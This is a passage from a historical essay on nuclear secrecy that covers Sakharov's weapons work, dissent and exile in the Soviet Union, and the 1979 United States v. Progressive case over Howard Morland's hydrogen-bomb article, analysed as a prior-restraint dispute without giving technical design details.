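After losing his clearance, Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but he could no longer advise the government on nuclear weapons or read the reports on which it based its decisions. The law still forbade him to reveal what he had learned. The Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1954) called his suspension "official ostracism". He was the most prominent of many scientists who lost clearances in these years. The hearing also gave other advisers a reason to be less frank, since Robb had used a confidential recommendation against one of the people who signed it.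 The commission published the transcript, so many Americans first read parts of the 1949 advice as evidence against Oppenheimer.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said that the process was flawed and violated the commission's own regulations, and that more evidence of bias and unfairness had emerged since.

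## Andrei Sakharov and Soviet weapons secrecy, 1948–1989

In the weeks after the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, the Soviet government secretly gave its highest honors to Andrei Sakharov. He was a 32-year-old physicist whose ideas had shaped the thermonuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. For more than fourteen years afterwards, he had access to nuclear secrets and sometimes to the country's leader, and he used both to argue against nuclear tests. He lost his access in 1968, after foreign newspapers published his essay on war and intellectual freedom.

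### Life at the Installation

In June 1948 the government assigned Sakharov to a group under the theoretical physicist Igor Tamm that was to design a hydrogen bomb. He had already refused two offers to leave pure physics, but this time "nobody bothered to ask my consent", he recalled. In March 1950 he moved to the weapons laboratory at Sarov, about 500 kilometers from Moscow. The move cut him off almost totally from the outside world, according to *Chapter 3. «The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* in sakharov.space's online biography. Barbed wire surrounded the town, maps did not show it, and official papers used code names such as Arzamas-16. The physicists called it "the Installation". Sarov is still a closed city, although it has opened a museum of nuclear weapons (Rindzevičiūtė, 2025, *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city*).

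Prisoners had built the laboratory's plants, roads and houses, and every morning until 1953 Sakharov saw columns of them pass his windows with guard dogs. The leading scientists lived comfortably. Sakharov had a very high salary and half of a well-equipped cottage, and his Stalin Prize included cash, a car and a country house.

The decrees that honored Sakharov were secret, and only the country's leaders and a few colleagues knew what he had done. He could not discuss his weapons work with his father, who was also a physicist. In March 1962 he visited his mother wearing three gold stars, and she learned how highly the state valued him. An American physicist wrote in Physics Today's *Special Issue* (1990) that most physicists had never heard of Sakharov before 1968, although he had helped invent the tokamak, a device for magnetic fusion. When an American asked about him at a conference in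 Novosibirsk that year, the Soviet host warned that the question might bring a visit from the KGB, the secret police.

Inside the fence, the scientists had unusual freedoms. They discussed politics fairly openly and could read Western journals, including the Chicago scientists' *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1948 Sakharov told a KGB general that he would not join the Communist Party because he condemned its mass arrests. He kept his job. In December 1952 he and ten other physicists, including Flerov, wrote to Beria to protest a newspaper attack on Einstein's theories. They pointed out that atomic technology depended on relativity and quantum theory. The political purge that physicists had feared did not happen. The letter and the dispute were both secret, and the letter succeeded by appealing to the state's interest in the bomb.

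### What Sakharov knew about the tests

Shortly before the 1953 test, a colleague pointed out something the designers had overlooked: radioactive fallout would drift far beyond the test site. They used an American manual to work out where the fallout would go, and officials evacuated thousands of people from its path.

On 22 November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a more powerful design. According to Wellerstein's *Sakharov's turning point* (2014), the bomb could have yielded three megatons (three million tons of TNT), but the testers set it off at half strength, partly to limit fallout. The explosion still killed a soldier in a dugout 36 kilometers away and a girl whose ceiling collapsed 55 kilometers away. Sakharov knew of both deaths from the accident reports.

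At a banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast that Soviet bombs should always explode "over test sites and never over cities". Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, answered with an obscene joke whose point was that the scientists should supply the weapon and let others aim it. Sakharov wrote that he had always known this in the abstract, but now felt it as "the reality of life and death".

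Through his position, Sakharov knew much that the public could not, including the power of each bomb, the harm the tests had done and the plans for the next series. His report on the bomb's expected weight determined the size of the missile that later launched the first satellite. He seems to have known less about plans for war. In 1968 he was alarmed when Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the nuclear program, told him that the Soviet Union would answer a nuclear attack by striking every necessary target at once.

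### Counting deaths from fallout, 1957–1958

In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear program, asked Sakharov for an article attacking the American "clean bomb", which was supposed to leave little radioactive debris. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* reports that Sakharov treated the request as more than a propaganda exercise. Even a clean bomb releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon that enters every living thing and decays over thousands of years. Sakharov assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk of disease or genetic damage. The added risk to any one person was tiny, but he added it up across the world's population over 8,000 years. He concluded that a one-megaton clean bomb would eventually kill 6,600 people. The online biography gives another of his estimates, of up to 10,000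 deaths per megaton over 5,000 years, which apparently covers fallout more generally.

Edward Teller, a leading American bomb designer, argued that testing added only about 1 percent to the radiation people received from other sources. Teller and Sakharov could both be right, since a very small risk to each person can still mean many deaths across billions of people. The weaker part of Sakharov's estimate was the assumption that very small doses do harm in proportion to their size, which nobody could check directly because the extra deaths could not be told apart from ordinary cases of the same diseases. Sakharov thought distance in time did not excuse ignoring the harm, and wrote that only "an extreme lack of imagination" let people ignore suffering they could not see.

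The government published Sakharov's work because it was useful. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests, and he personally approved Sakharov's popular article on the dangers of testing. The article appeared that year in a magazine for foreign readers that the Soviet public could not read, though Soviet specialists had access to his technical paper in the journal *Atomic Energy*.

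The United States and Britain continued testing, and within months Khrushchev ordered preparations to resume. Sakharov responded with a five-point plan, which *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023) reproduces from his memoirs. He proposed that the country wait at least a year, since the Americans and British had said they needed no longer than that to finish their tests. Designers should modify the new bombs so that the armed forces could deploy them untested, and officials should give up the doctrine that every device needed a test. Computer calculations and small experiments would replace explosions. Kurchatov flew to Yalta but failed to persuade Khrushchev, and Soviet tests resumed on 30 September. All three countries stopped testing in November.

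### Khrushchev's reply, 1961

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists in the Kremlin that weapons tests would resume. Sakharov understood that the tests were meant to support Soviet policy on Berlin. He sent Khrushchev a note warning that testing would undermine the talks on a test ban and on disarmament, and start a new round of the arms race. Sakharov wrote in The New York Review of Books that Khrushchev put the note in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner.

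At the table, Khrushchev talked about the note for at least half an hour, growing red in the face. He said Sakharov was a good scientist but was poking his nose where it didn't belong. "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists," he said. The Soviet Union, he argued, had to negotiate from strength but could not say so in public. In von Hippel's (2017) summary, Khrushchev answered that the tests would show the United States that it could not intimidate the Soviet Union.

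Khrushchev's argument had some force, because he knew more than a physicist did about Berlin and about his own dealings with Washington. American officials could have made the same argument about Japan to the Chicago scientists. Khrushchev had won Sakharov's trust by exposing Stalin's crimes in 1956. Sakharov accepted his argument to some extent and went back to preparing the tests.

The largest Soviet nuclear test, on 30 October 1961, yielded at least 50 megatons and was the most powerful nuclear explosion in history. Sakharov had directed the bomb's design and halved its yield to reduce the harm. At 6,600 deaths per megaton, the reduced bomb would still cause some 330,000 deaths over 8,000 years. He then worried that no bomber could deliver such a weapon and considered putting it in a giant torpedo to destroy ports. He dropped the idea when a rear admiral told him it was repugnant, according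 to the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*.

In *Patriotic Work*, Perutz sees two Sakharovs who hardly communicated, a cold-blooded inventor of bombs and a fearless campaigner for human rights. The torpedo supports this reading, but the fallout estimates do not, because Sakharov calculated the deaths from tests while he was designing the bombs. He believed that the weapons prevented war and that many of the tests were unnecessary.

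### The duplicate test, 1962

By the autumn of 1962 Sarov and a rival laboratory had independently designed very similar warheads. Sakharov thought testing both would double the deaths without making the country safer. When he could not persuade Slavsky to cancel one test, he told Yevgeny Zababakhin, the rival laboratory's director, that he was willing to give up his own. The rival laboratory tested its device first, on 25 September. It was as powerful as the designers had calculated, but heavier than the Sarov design. The ministry scheduled the Sarov test anyway.

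On the eve of the test, Sakharov phoned Slavsky and threatened to resign. "We're not holding you by the throat," Slavsky replied. Sakharov then reached Khrushchev by phone in Ashkhabad and begged him to intervene. The next day he spoke to one of Khrushchev's advisers, but Slavsky had secretly brought the test forward by several hours, and the aircraft was already over the target. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept. He said the most terrible lesson of his life was that "you can't sit on two chairs at once".

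The military had some reason to want the second test, since the lighter warhead was untested and better suited to missiles. But this time nobody could tell Sakharov that he lacked the relevant facts, because the question was technical and he had helped direct one of the two designs. He spoke to Khrushchev himself and still failed to stop the test, because the ministry controlled the schedule.

Sakharov stayed at the Installation partly because he thought his presence there might be decisive in a future crisis. His influence seemed to grow in 1963, when the Soviet Union signed a treaty he had supported that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

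### From memoranda to samizdat, 1967–1968

In February 1967 Sakharov wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, in defense of four arrested dissidents. The ministry removed him from one of his posts and cut his pay almost in half, but let him keep his access to secrets.

That July he sent the leadership a secret memorandum advising it to accept a US proposal that neither country build defenses against ballistic missiles. The American Institute of Physics' *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility* explains that he feared a missile shield would set off a new race in defensive and offensive weapons. It would also weaken deterrence, which depended on each side being sure that the other could strike back. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *SAKHAROV'S ADVICE ON ABM DEFENSE*, he was willing to allow limited defenses.

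Sakharov also asked to publish an article on the subject in a Soviet newspaper, arguing that it would help American scientists restrain their hawks. The authorities refused. The Central Committee of the Communist Party also blocked an article on nuclear war and the role of intellectuals that he had written with a journalist for *Literaturnaya gazeta*. That article appeared without his knowledge in *Political Diary*, which he described as "something like samizdat for higher officials".

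In early 1968 Sakharov wrote a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, for samizdat, the Soviet practice of circulating texts that no censor had approved. Readers typed several copies at once with carbon paper and passed them on. In the essay he warned of nuclear war, famine and pollution, described Stalin's crimes, and proposed that the capitalist and socialist systems gradually converge. In its opening, printed as *The opening paragraphs of Sakharov's Reflections on Progress*, he called for policy based on "unprejudiced, unfearing open discussions", which he had not found in the Kremlin on the subject of nuclear testing.

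Sakharov made little effort to hide the essay. A secretary at the Installation retyped it, and the KGB got a copy. On 1 April he took a typescript to Moscow for the historian Roy Medvedev, who planned to make a dozen or more carbon copies and warned him that some might go abroad. In *Sakharov*, a memoir extract published by TIME, Sakharov recalls replying that he had taken this into account. The two men communicated in writing in case the room was bugged.

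In June Yuli Khariton, the Installation's scientific director, passed on the KGB head's request that Sakharov withdraw the essay. Sakharov answered that it was too late. In mid-June the dissident Andrei Amalrik gave a copy to Karel van het Reve, the Moscow correspondent of the Dutch newspaper *Het Parool*, who sent the text to Amsterdam by telephone, according to sakharov.space. *Het Parool* began printing it on 6 July. Four days later Sakharov heard the news on a foreign radio station, and the next morning he left his office for the last time. *The New York Times* published the full text on 22 July.

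Slavsky asked Sakharov to declare that the essay had appeared abroad without his permission and did not reflect his views, according to sakharov.space's *Chapter 4. The Turning Point*. Sakharov refused. In August Khariton told him to stay in Moscow for the time being, which ended his secret work. The following year he returned to the physics institute where he had been a student, at a much lower salary. The essay had revealed no weapons secrets, so the state took away his clearance for his political opinions and for making them public.

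### Secrecy after the clearance

Sakharov kept his pledge of secrecy for the rest of his life. In The New York Review of Books in 1974, he objected to being called the "father of the hydrogen bomb" because the invention was collective, but he would not say how the work had been divided. Even decades later, he wrote very little about classified work in his memoirs.

The state nevertheless treated his knowledge as a reason to keep him in the country. While he worked on weapons, it had barred him from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed disarmament. According to the Nobel Prize Museum's *Sakharov under surveillance*, it also refused to let him collect his 1975 Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. In 1985 the Politburo discussed whether his wife, Elena Bonner, could go abroad for medical treatment. In the minutes, which the Wilson Center published as *Meeting of the Politburo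 of the CC CPSU* (1985), the KGB chairman said Sakharov himself could not leave. The nuclear ministry objected because he knew "the entire path of development of our atomic weapons".

By then he had been away from secret work for seventeen years. The officials were speaking in private, so the ministry's fear was probably genuine, but they spent most of the discussion on how the West would use the case for propaganda. That September Sakharov signed a statement accepting the government's right to keep him from traveling, according to Papers Past's *Dissident 'signed away his rights'*. The political climate had changed greatly by late 1988, when the authorities let him visit the United States.

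The Soviet authorities exiled him within the country for a different reason. In January 1980 he had told Western reporters that Soviet troops should leave Afghanistan. On 22 January KGB officers stopped him on his way to work and put him on a flight to Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners. He was never charged or tried. Sakharov.space's *Chapter 6. In Exile* describes a policeman at his door day and night, microphones in every room and a device that jammed foreign radio. Bonner carried his statements to Moscow until 1984, when the authorities confined her to Gorky too. The KGB also stole his memoirs more than once. Sakharov writes that in October 1982 it took 500 typed pages and 900 handwritten ones.

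A secret report of 9 December 1986, translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *Release Sakharov & Bonner* (2017), gave the official reasons for Sakharov's exile, accusing him of encouraging foreign interference and confrontation with the Soviet Union. The report, co-written by the KGB chairman, recommended letting him return. The government freed him that month, and a Soviet diplomat quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sakharov Exile Ends; He'll Return to Post in Moscow* attributed the release to "a new line in these humanitarian questions". Sakharov won a seat in the Soviet parliament in 1989 and died that December.

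### Why Sakharov could dissent

Sakharov's prestige limited his punishment, though it did not win him the policy arguments. He lost half his salary for defending dissidents in 1967, and later his job for *Reflections*. Sakharov reports that a driver from Dushanbe who mailed the essay to a friend got three years in a labor camp. The CIA's *The Sakharov Case* (1984) concluded that his standing at home and abroad had forced the leadership to treat him as a special case. The Academy of Sciences censured him twice but never expelled him. Expulsion required a secret ballot, which the government might have lost.

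His work also gave the essay its authority. The Nation's *A Bombmaker of Conscience* calls its contents naïve and says they mattered because of who wrote them. Sakharov himself said its basic ideas were neither very new nor original. He listed his part in the bomb and his special knowledge of nuclear war among his reasons for speaking out, though an acquaintance writing for Science for Peace was sure he would have taken the same political path without the bomb. The acquaintance may be right about his convictions, but the essay sold 18 million copies around the world in 1968 and 1969, and an unknown physicist's essay would hardly have done so.

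Samizdat and the foreign press then circulated Sakharov's essay, which no Soviet institution would publish. In 1945 American scientists could take their case against the May-Johnson bill to Congress and the newspapers, but Sakharov had no independent legislature to lobby and no uncensored newspaper to write for. Foreign radio carried news of his essay back to Soviet listeners, and Western governments later made his exile a diplomatic issue.

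Few weapons scientists could have done what Sakharov did. Most could not reach the country's leader directly and had no medals to protect them. One of Sakharov's subordinates relied on him to get an idea for limiting tests to Khrushchev. Prestige and knowledge also did not make other scientists dissent. Sakharov complained that his associates did not share his view that atmospheric testing was a crime. Khariton had comparable standing and knew the weapons just as well, but when he read *Reflections*, he told Sakharov that its content was awful.

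## The Progressive case, 1979

The Soviet government ended Sakharov's access to weapons secrets after he published an essay that contained none. Howard Morland, an American freelance writer, had no such access. He worked out the basic principles of the hydrogen bomb from open sources and interviews. In March 1979, the United States government persuaded Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, to forbid The Progressive magazine from printing his article. The case tested whether the born-secret rule could be used to silence people who had never agreed to keep nuclear secrets.

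### Morland's research

*The Progressive* was a left-wing political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its managing editor, Samuel Day, had previously edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1978 he and the editor, Erwin Knoll, asked Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland had been an air force officer, a commercial pilot and a carpenter, and had taken only a few science courses in college.

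*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) gives the fullest account of the affair. Its four authors were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory near Chicago that did not design weapons. They had reviewed Morland's draft and testified against the government, so they were not neutral, but they quote at length from both sides' court papers.

Morland spent six months reading encyclopedias and the *Congressional Record*, touring weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials and scientists. The Department of Energy arranged many of the visits. During a talk in a dormitory at the University of Alabama, he asked an audience of about thirty students whether anyone knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. One student's answer was close enough to the truth that the government later censored it from Morland's affidavit.

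He called his method a process of elimination, in which he kept asking knowledgeable people whether his diagrams were accurate. Weapons makers enjoyed "talking shop", he wrote, and they also had to promote their work to Congress and recruit staff, so they had learned to talk about it without using classified words. His article therefore drew on insiders' reactions as well as library research. Those reactions were hints he could not have found in an encyclopedia, and the rule against confirming or denying Restricted Data exists to prevent such hints.

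Morland and the editors thought the secrecy itself was the story. Morland quoted Oppenheimer's remark that responsible people do not offer opinions where they believe somebody else knows the truth. He concluded that even the appearance of a government monopoly on knowledge would keep citizens from criticizing the weapons program. That appearance would be gone if an amateur could discover what many people considered the ultimate secret. Morland had already encountered the secrecy in October 1978, when the Department of Energy classified a list of his questions about plutonium production that Congressman Ronald Dellums had sent it.

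For this reason the editors would not remove the technical passages, but even sympathetic readers doubted that Morland needed them. The Argonne physicists told Day that Morland could make his case with much less detail. One of them, George Stanford, also warned that publication might take some of the mystique out of hydrogen bombs and so encourage research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day replied that mystique had never stopped a government with the necessary scientists and industry, and that it mainly kept the American public from asking questions.

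### From the draft to the restraining order

Day sent drafts to several reviewers. One of them, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist there. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

The editors then submitted the article themselves. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found that the department received it on 27 February with a letter from Day asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. The department's general counsel telephoned on 1 March to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, visited the editors and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages, about a fifth of the text. On 7 March their lawyer answered that the magazine would publish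 unless the government promptly obtained a court order.

The government sued on 8 March. The only federal judge in Madison withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Warren. On 9 March he issued a temporary restraining order, which banned publication until a fuller hearing. He said that "you can't speak freely when you are dead" and that he would want to think a long time before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

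On 10 March James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned editors at four major newspapers, partly to keep anyone else from printing the article. When one of them asked whether he cared about the legal precedent or the article itself, Schlesinger said he cared about both and that "either would be sufficient."

The press was cautious at first. On 11 March *The New York Times* said a monthly magazine could tolerate a week or two of restraint. Two weeks later it argued that the government had failed to prove its case, and in May the board of the American Society of Newspaper Editors voted unanimously to support the magazine's appeal.

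### The government's two arguments

The government's first argument was that the editors were about to violate the Atomic Energy Act, and that the Act allowed a court to stop them in advance. It said it did not matter whether Morland's article was original work. It argued that Congress had accepted the "classified at birth" doctrine by leaving the Atomic Energy Commission's interpretation of the law unchanged.

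The Act required that the editors have reason to expect harm from publication. The government argued in its complaint that they did, because officials had told them to expect it. Knoll and Day swore that they did not believe the article would cause harm. Under the government's reasoning, officials could give any outside writer the required reason to expect harm by warning that an article was dangerous, before any court had decided whether the warning was correct.

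Second, the government argued that publication would do such grave harm that a court could forbid it even without a statute. The standard came from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. The government's lawyers worded their complaint to fit this test.

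The defense replied that the Act did not authorize prior restraint, or was unconstitutionally vague if it did. It also argued that the information was already public and so could not give a foreign country any new advantage. It cited Judge Learned Hand's ruling in an Espionage Act case that condensing and rearranging public information did not create such an advantage.

### Warren's decision

On 26 March Warren granted a preliminary injunction, barring publication until a final judgment. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and imaginative scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. To show that a basic idea could be valuable even if it seemed obvious afterwards, he cited French physicists who left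 a simple feature of the chain reaction out of their equation in the late 1930s, an error nobody noticed for about a year.

Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case in three ways. The Vietnam study described events that were three to twenty years old, while Morland's article concerned a weapon in current use. In 1971 the government showed little danger beyond embarrassment. Most importantly, no statute specifically covered the Vietnam study, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covered information on nuclear weapons. He held that the Act was not vague as applied to this article, and that "communicates" included publishing in a magazine.

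Warren also relied on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court said that a government at war could stop publication of the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. He reasoned that because a nuclear war could now begin without warning, technical information about the hydrogen bomb was comparable to troop movements.

The comparison with publishing a ship's sailing date is the weakest part of the decision. An enemy who learns a sailing date can sink the ship that week. A government that read Morland's article would still have needed fission bombs, advanced industry and a testing program. According to a government affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's own selection of the evidence, the existing thermonuclear powers had taken two to nine years to get from a first fission explosion to a hydrogen bomb. The article could have saved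 another country only part of that time. How fast a nuclear war might start doesn't affect how fast a reader could build the weapon. Warren found that the harm would be immediate, but he wrote mostly about what the article "could" do.

The injunction was easier to justify under the Act, which does not require the harm to be immediate. That raises the question of whether Congress can authorize prior restraint on weaker grounds than the First Amendment otherwise demands. Warren did not have to answer it, because he found that the government had met both the Act's test and the First Amendment's.

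The judge's main reason for blocking publication was what he called the "disparity of risk". A wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct it. Nobody could correct a wrong ruling against the government if it helped bring about a thermonuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

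Warren was reluctant to make history. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement, and he offered to appoint five mediators: two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The plan failed, and he issued the injunction that afternoon. A news report, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, called it the first time an American court had in effect censored the press. That slightly exaggerates, since courts had briefly delayed publication of the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but this injunction lasted much longer.

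### Secrecy in the courtroom

Warren decided the case on affidavits and the lawyers' arguments, without hearing witnesses. On 14 March he had ordered the parties to file sensitive papers in secret, and the public saw only versions that officials had redacted. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read the secret filings but could not tell their clients what the filings contained. Morland and the editors were excluded from part of the case because they refused clearances, which would have required them to sign agreements restricting what they could publish.

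The rules hampered the defense's experts even more. According to *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the Justice Department refused to clear three physicists before the hearing on 26 March, and two others declined clearances on principle. All five gave affidavits for the magazine, but none could legally read the article.

Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, had never worked on weapons or seen secret information about hydrogen bombs. He wrote an affidavit showing how a physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from textbooks and published articles. The government decided that his reasoning was secret, so he had to divide the affidavit into a public part and a closed one. Officials later released a censored version of the closed part without the page numbers of his references, but they had left those numbers in the list attached to the public part. Anyone who compared the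 two could see which pages the government considered sensitive.

In the secret filings, two government consultants, Jack Rosengren and William Grayson, also claimed that Morland must have had a great deal of guidance from somebody with access to secret designs. DeVolpi and colleagues believe that this claim strongly influenced the court. Morland learned of the charge and denied it, but he could not answer it properly because he could not read the analysis behind it. When the Argonne physicists examined that analysis after the case, they found nothing to justify the charge, and the government never prosecuted anyone for such a leak.

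The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which supported the magazine, asked Warren to appoint independent experts. He refused because he thought they would only add to the opinions he already had. This left Warren, who had no training in physics, to choose between experts who could not question each other. He found that no public source correctly described the American type of weapon, a finding that closely follows a sentence in Rosengren's affidavit.

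### Bethe, Postol and Kidder

The government's most eminent witness was Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950. In an affidavit that Warren called impressive, Bethe swore that sizable parts of Morland's text were Restricted Data because they correctly described the essentials of the weapon, despite several technical errors. He did not believe that these ideas appeared in the public literature or that scientists outside the government's programs knew them. Bethe had led a panel that assessed foreign nuclear weapons, and he thought publication would substantially speed up the work of countries that did not yet have a hydrogen bomb.

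Postol testified in writing that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions "not within years, but within hours" of seeing a diagram that Edward Teller had published in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. Seven other physicists made similar statements.

Government lawyers dismissed the magazine's experts as people who had never designed a thermonuclear weapon. This was true of Postol but not of Ray Kidder, a senior physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory who had once had extensive responsibility for designing such weapons. Kidder called Rosengren's affidavit misleading and partly wrong, but the government kept most of his detailed explanation secret, so the public could not judge the reasoning of the magazine's best-qualified witness.

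Bethe and Kidder continued the argument in private letters. On 1 May Kidder wrote that a foreign team searching the literature would certainly find the relevant articles and deduce the secret by reading them together. Bethe replied that Kidder had identified the source of their disagreement, which was whether to consider the published articles separately or as a collection. They agreed on much of the physics but disagreed about how much work it took to recognize which scattered facts belonged together. A public hearing could have centered on that question.

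The evidence on that point is mixed. Kosta Tsipis, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that he had easily deduced one of the disputed ideas in 1973. But Rathjens had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. Postol's estimate of a few hours is probably too low, because he had read Morland's draft before working out his derivation, and it is much easier to derive an answer one already knows. The Argonne physicists admitted that the draft contained a couple of ideas that had not occurred to them, although they had never tried to solve the problem.

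Bethe had the opposite difficulty, because he had known the answer for decades. One defense affidavit argued that people who work with secret information find it hard to judge what others can deduce without it. A national team of physicists would probably have reached Morland's conclusions without him, but his article might have saved them some time. Tsipis said in his affidavit that the article was nowhere near enough to build a weapon but could shorten the work, and the government quoted the second point in a secret brief.

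### The Argonne letter

In April the four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. When they reviewed Morland's draft in February, they could not tell how closely it matched a real weapon. Since then, senior officials and weapons scientists had sworn in public affidavits that it was essentially correct. The physicists told Glenn that the affidavits were a breach of security by the government, possibly a deliberate one.

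Glenn's staff waited several weeks before sending the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it. Officials had some reason to, since the letter directed readers to the most revealing passages in the affidavits. But those affidavits were already public, and classifying the letter also suppressed a complaint about the department's own carelessness. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed excerpts on 11 June. The department obtained a court order against further publication, but two days later the newspaper printed the whole letter.

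DeVolpi and colleagues report that neither their employer, Argonne, nor the Department of Energy pressed them to stay silent, and that classification officers helped two of them get the clearances they needed to assist the defense. Kidder and his colleague Hugh DeWitt also testified against the government while working at Livermore. Laboratory staff had gained some freedom to dissent since 1950, when the commission ordered its scientists not to discuss thermonuclear weapons at all. But after the case collapsed, newspapers reported that the Energy Department suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore of leaking secrets. The Justice Department investigated and announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone.

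### The reports on the library shelves

That spring Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, found a 1956 report on weapons development on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. Officials had mistakenly declassified it and a 1958 report, and both had been available for several years. The government conceded that the 1958 report revealed all the ideas it was trying to keep out of the magazine. Gerald Marsh, one of the Argonne physicists, testified that the 1956 report contained everything accurate in Morland's article and went far beyond it.

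The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused on 15 June in a second ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). The public order was one page long, and he put his reasons in a secret appendix that the editors could not read. He relied on an earlier decision holding that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. Readers discount rumors but believe an official in a position to know, so a guess in a newspaper does less damage than a government statement. Warren decided that an accidental declassification was not official disclosure, especially since officials had removed the reports once they discovered the error. He could not tell whether foreign agents had already read them.

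Warren dealt reasonably with the newspaper and magazine articles that the defense had also cited, which were speculative and incomplete. His reasoning is weaker for the two reports, which were authoritative because weapons scientists had written them for the government. A foreign reader would have trusted them whether or not an official had meant to release them. If the injunction was meant to keep other countries from learning the secret, the question was who had read the reports, and Warren acknowledged that he did not know.

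### The Hansen letter and the end of the case

The magazine appealed, but the appeals court and the Supreme Court both declined to speed up the case. In August the government told the appeals court that the First Amendment did not protect technical information, because such information was not essential to expressing ideas. The *Chicago Tribune* answered in an editorial that many public disputes depend on technical questions, so this rule would weaken free speech where people increasingly needed it.

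Before the court could rule, Charles Hansen published another description of the bomb. Hansen was a 32-year-old computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had held a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The winner would be the first person whose entry the Department of Energy classified. In late August he sent Senator Charles Percy an 18-page letter that included his own design. He wanted to show how much an outsider could work out, and he asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets.

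The department classified Hansen's letter and obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing it. But Hansen had sent copies to other newspapers, and on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* published it. The government withdrew its case against *The Progressive* the next day, saying that the letter had revealed the secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without an opinion (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine published Morland's article in November, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

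Hansen's letter is good evidence that the secret was easy to find, because he had not seen Morland's article. But it is not the proof it is often taken to be. He wrote it after months of publicity about the lawsuit, and DeWitt had sent him a copy of the Argonne letter, so he had clues that a researcher working in 1978 would have lacked.

### What the case settled

A federal judge had used the Atomic Energy Act to stop an article by someone with no access to official secrets, and the order had held for six months. The columnist Anthony Lewis called this a dangerous precedent that other administrations and courts could use. The case has limited legal weight because Warren's decisions were preliminary rulings by a trial court, no higher court reviewed his reasoning, and other judges do not have to follow his rulings.

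The case left the main constitutional questions open. No court decided whether information produced by a private citizen can be secret from birth, or whether the First Amendment fully protects technical information. Warren also found grave and immediate harm, so he did not rule that Restricted Data status alone justified prior restraint. The parties did not argue about whether the government could have prosecuted the magazine after publication, so the case does not show that Morland would have been safe publishing without asking anyone.

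By withdrawing, the government avoided a possible defeat on appeal and kept the born-secret doctrine intact. Two congressional subcommittees held hearings on the case, but Congress did not change the law.

### Whether the government should have sued

The most serious criticism of the government is that its lawsuit confirmed the secret. The government admitted in a closed memorandum that the litigation and its circumstances confirmed that the restricted parts of the article were "in fact essentially correct". If officials had made no comment, Morland would have been an amateur with a plausible theory, and foreign scientists could not have been sure that he was right. A competent team could still have checked many of his ideas with its own calculations, so DeVolpi and colleagues go too far when they say that the article had essentially no value to another nation without official verification.

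Warren's argument about unequal risks is reasonable when a mistake could be irreversible. It best supports the temporary order of 9 March, since a short delay did the magazine little harm and gave him time to study the evidence. But a judge must also consider how likely the disaster is. If any chance of contributing to a nuclear war is enough, the government could obtain an injunction against almost any article on nuclear weapons. Warren had found only that publication might help some countries build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and several other things would still have to happen before that led to a war.

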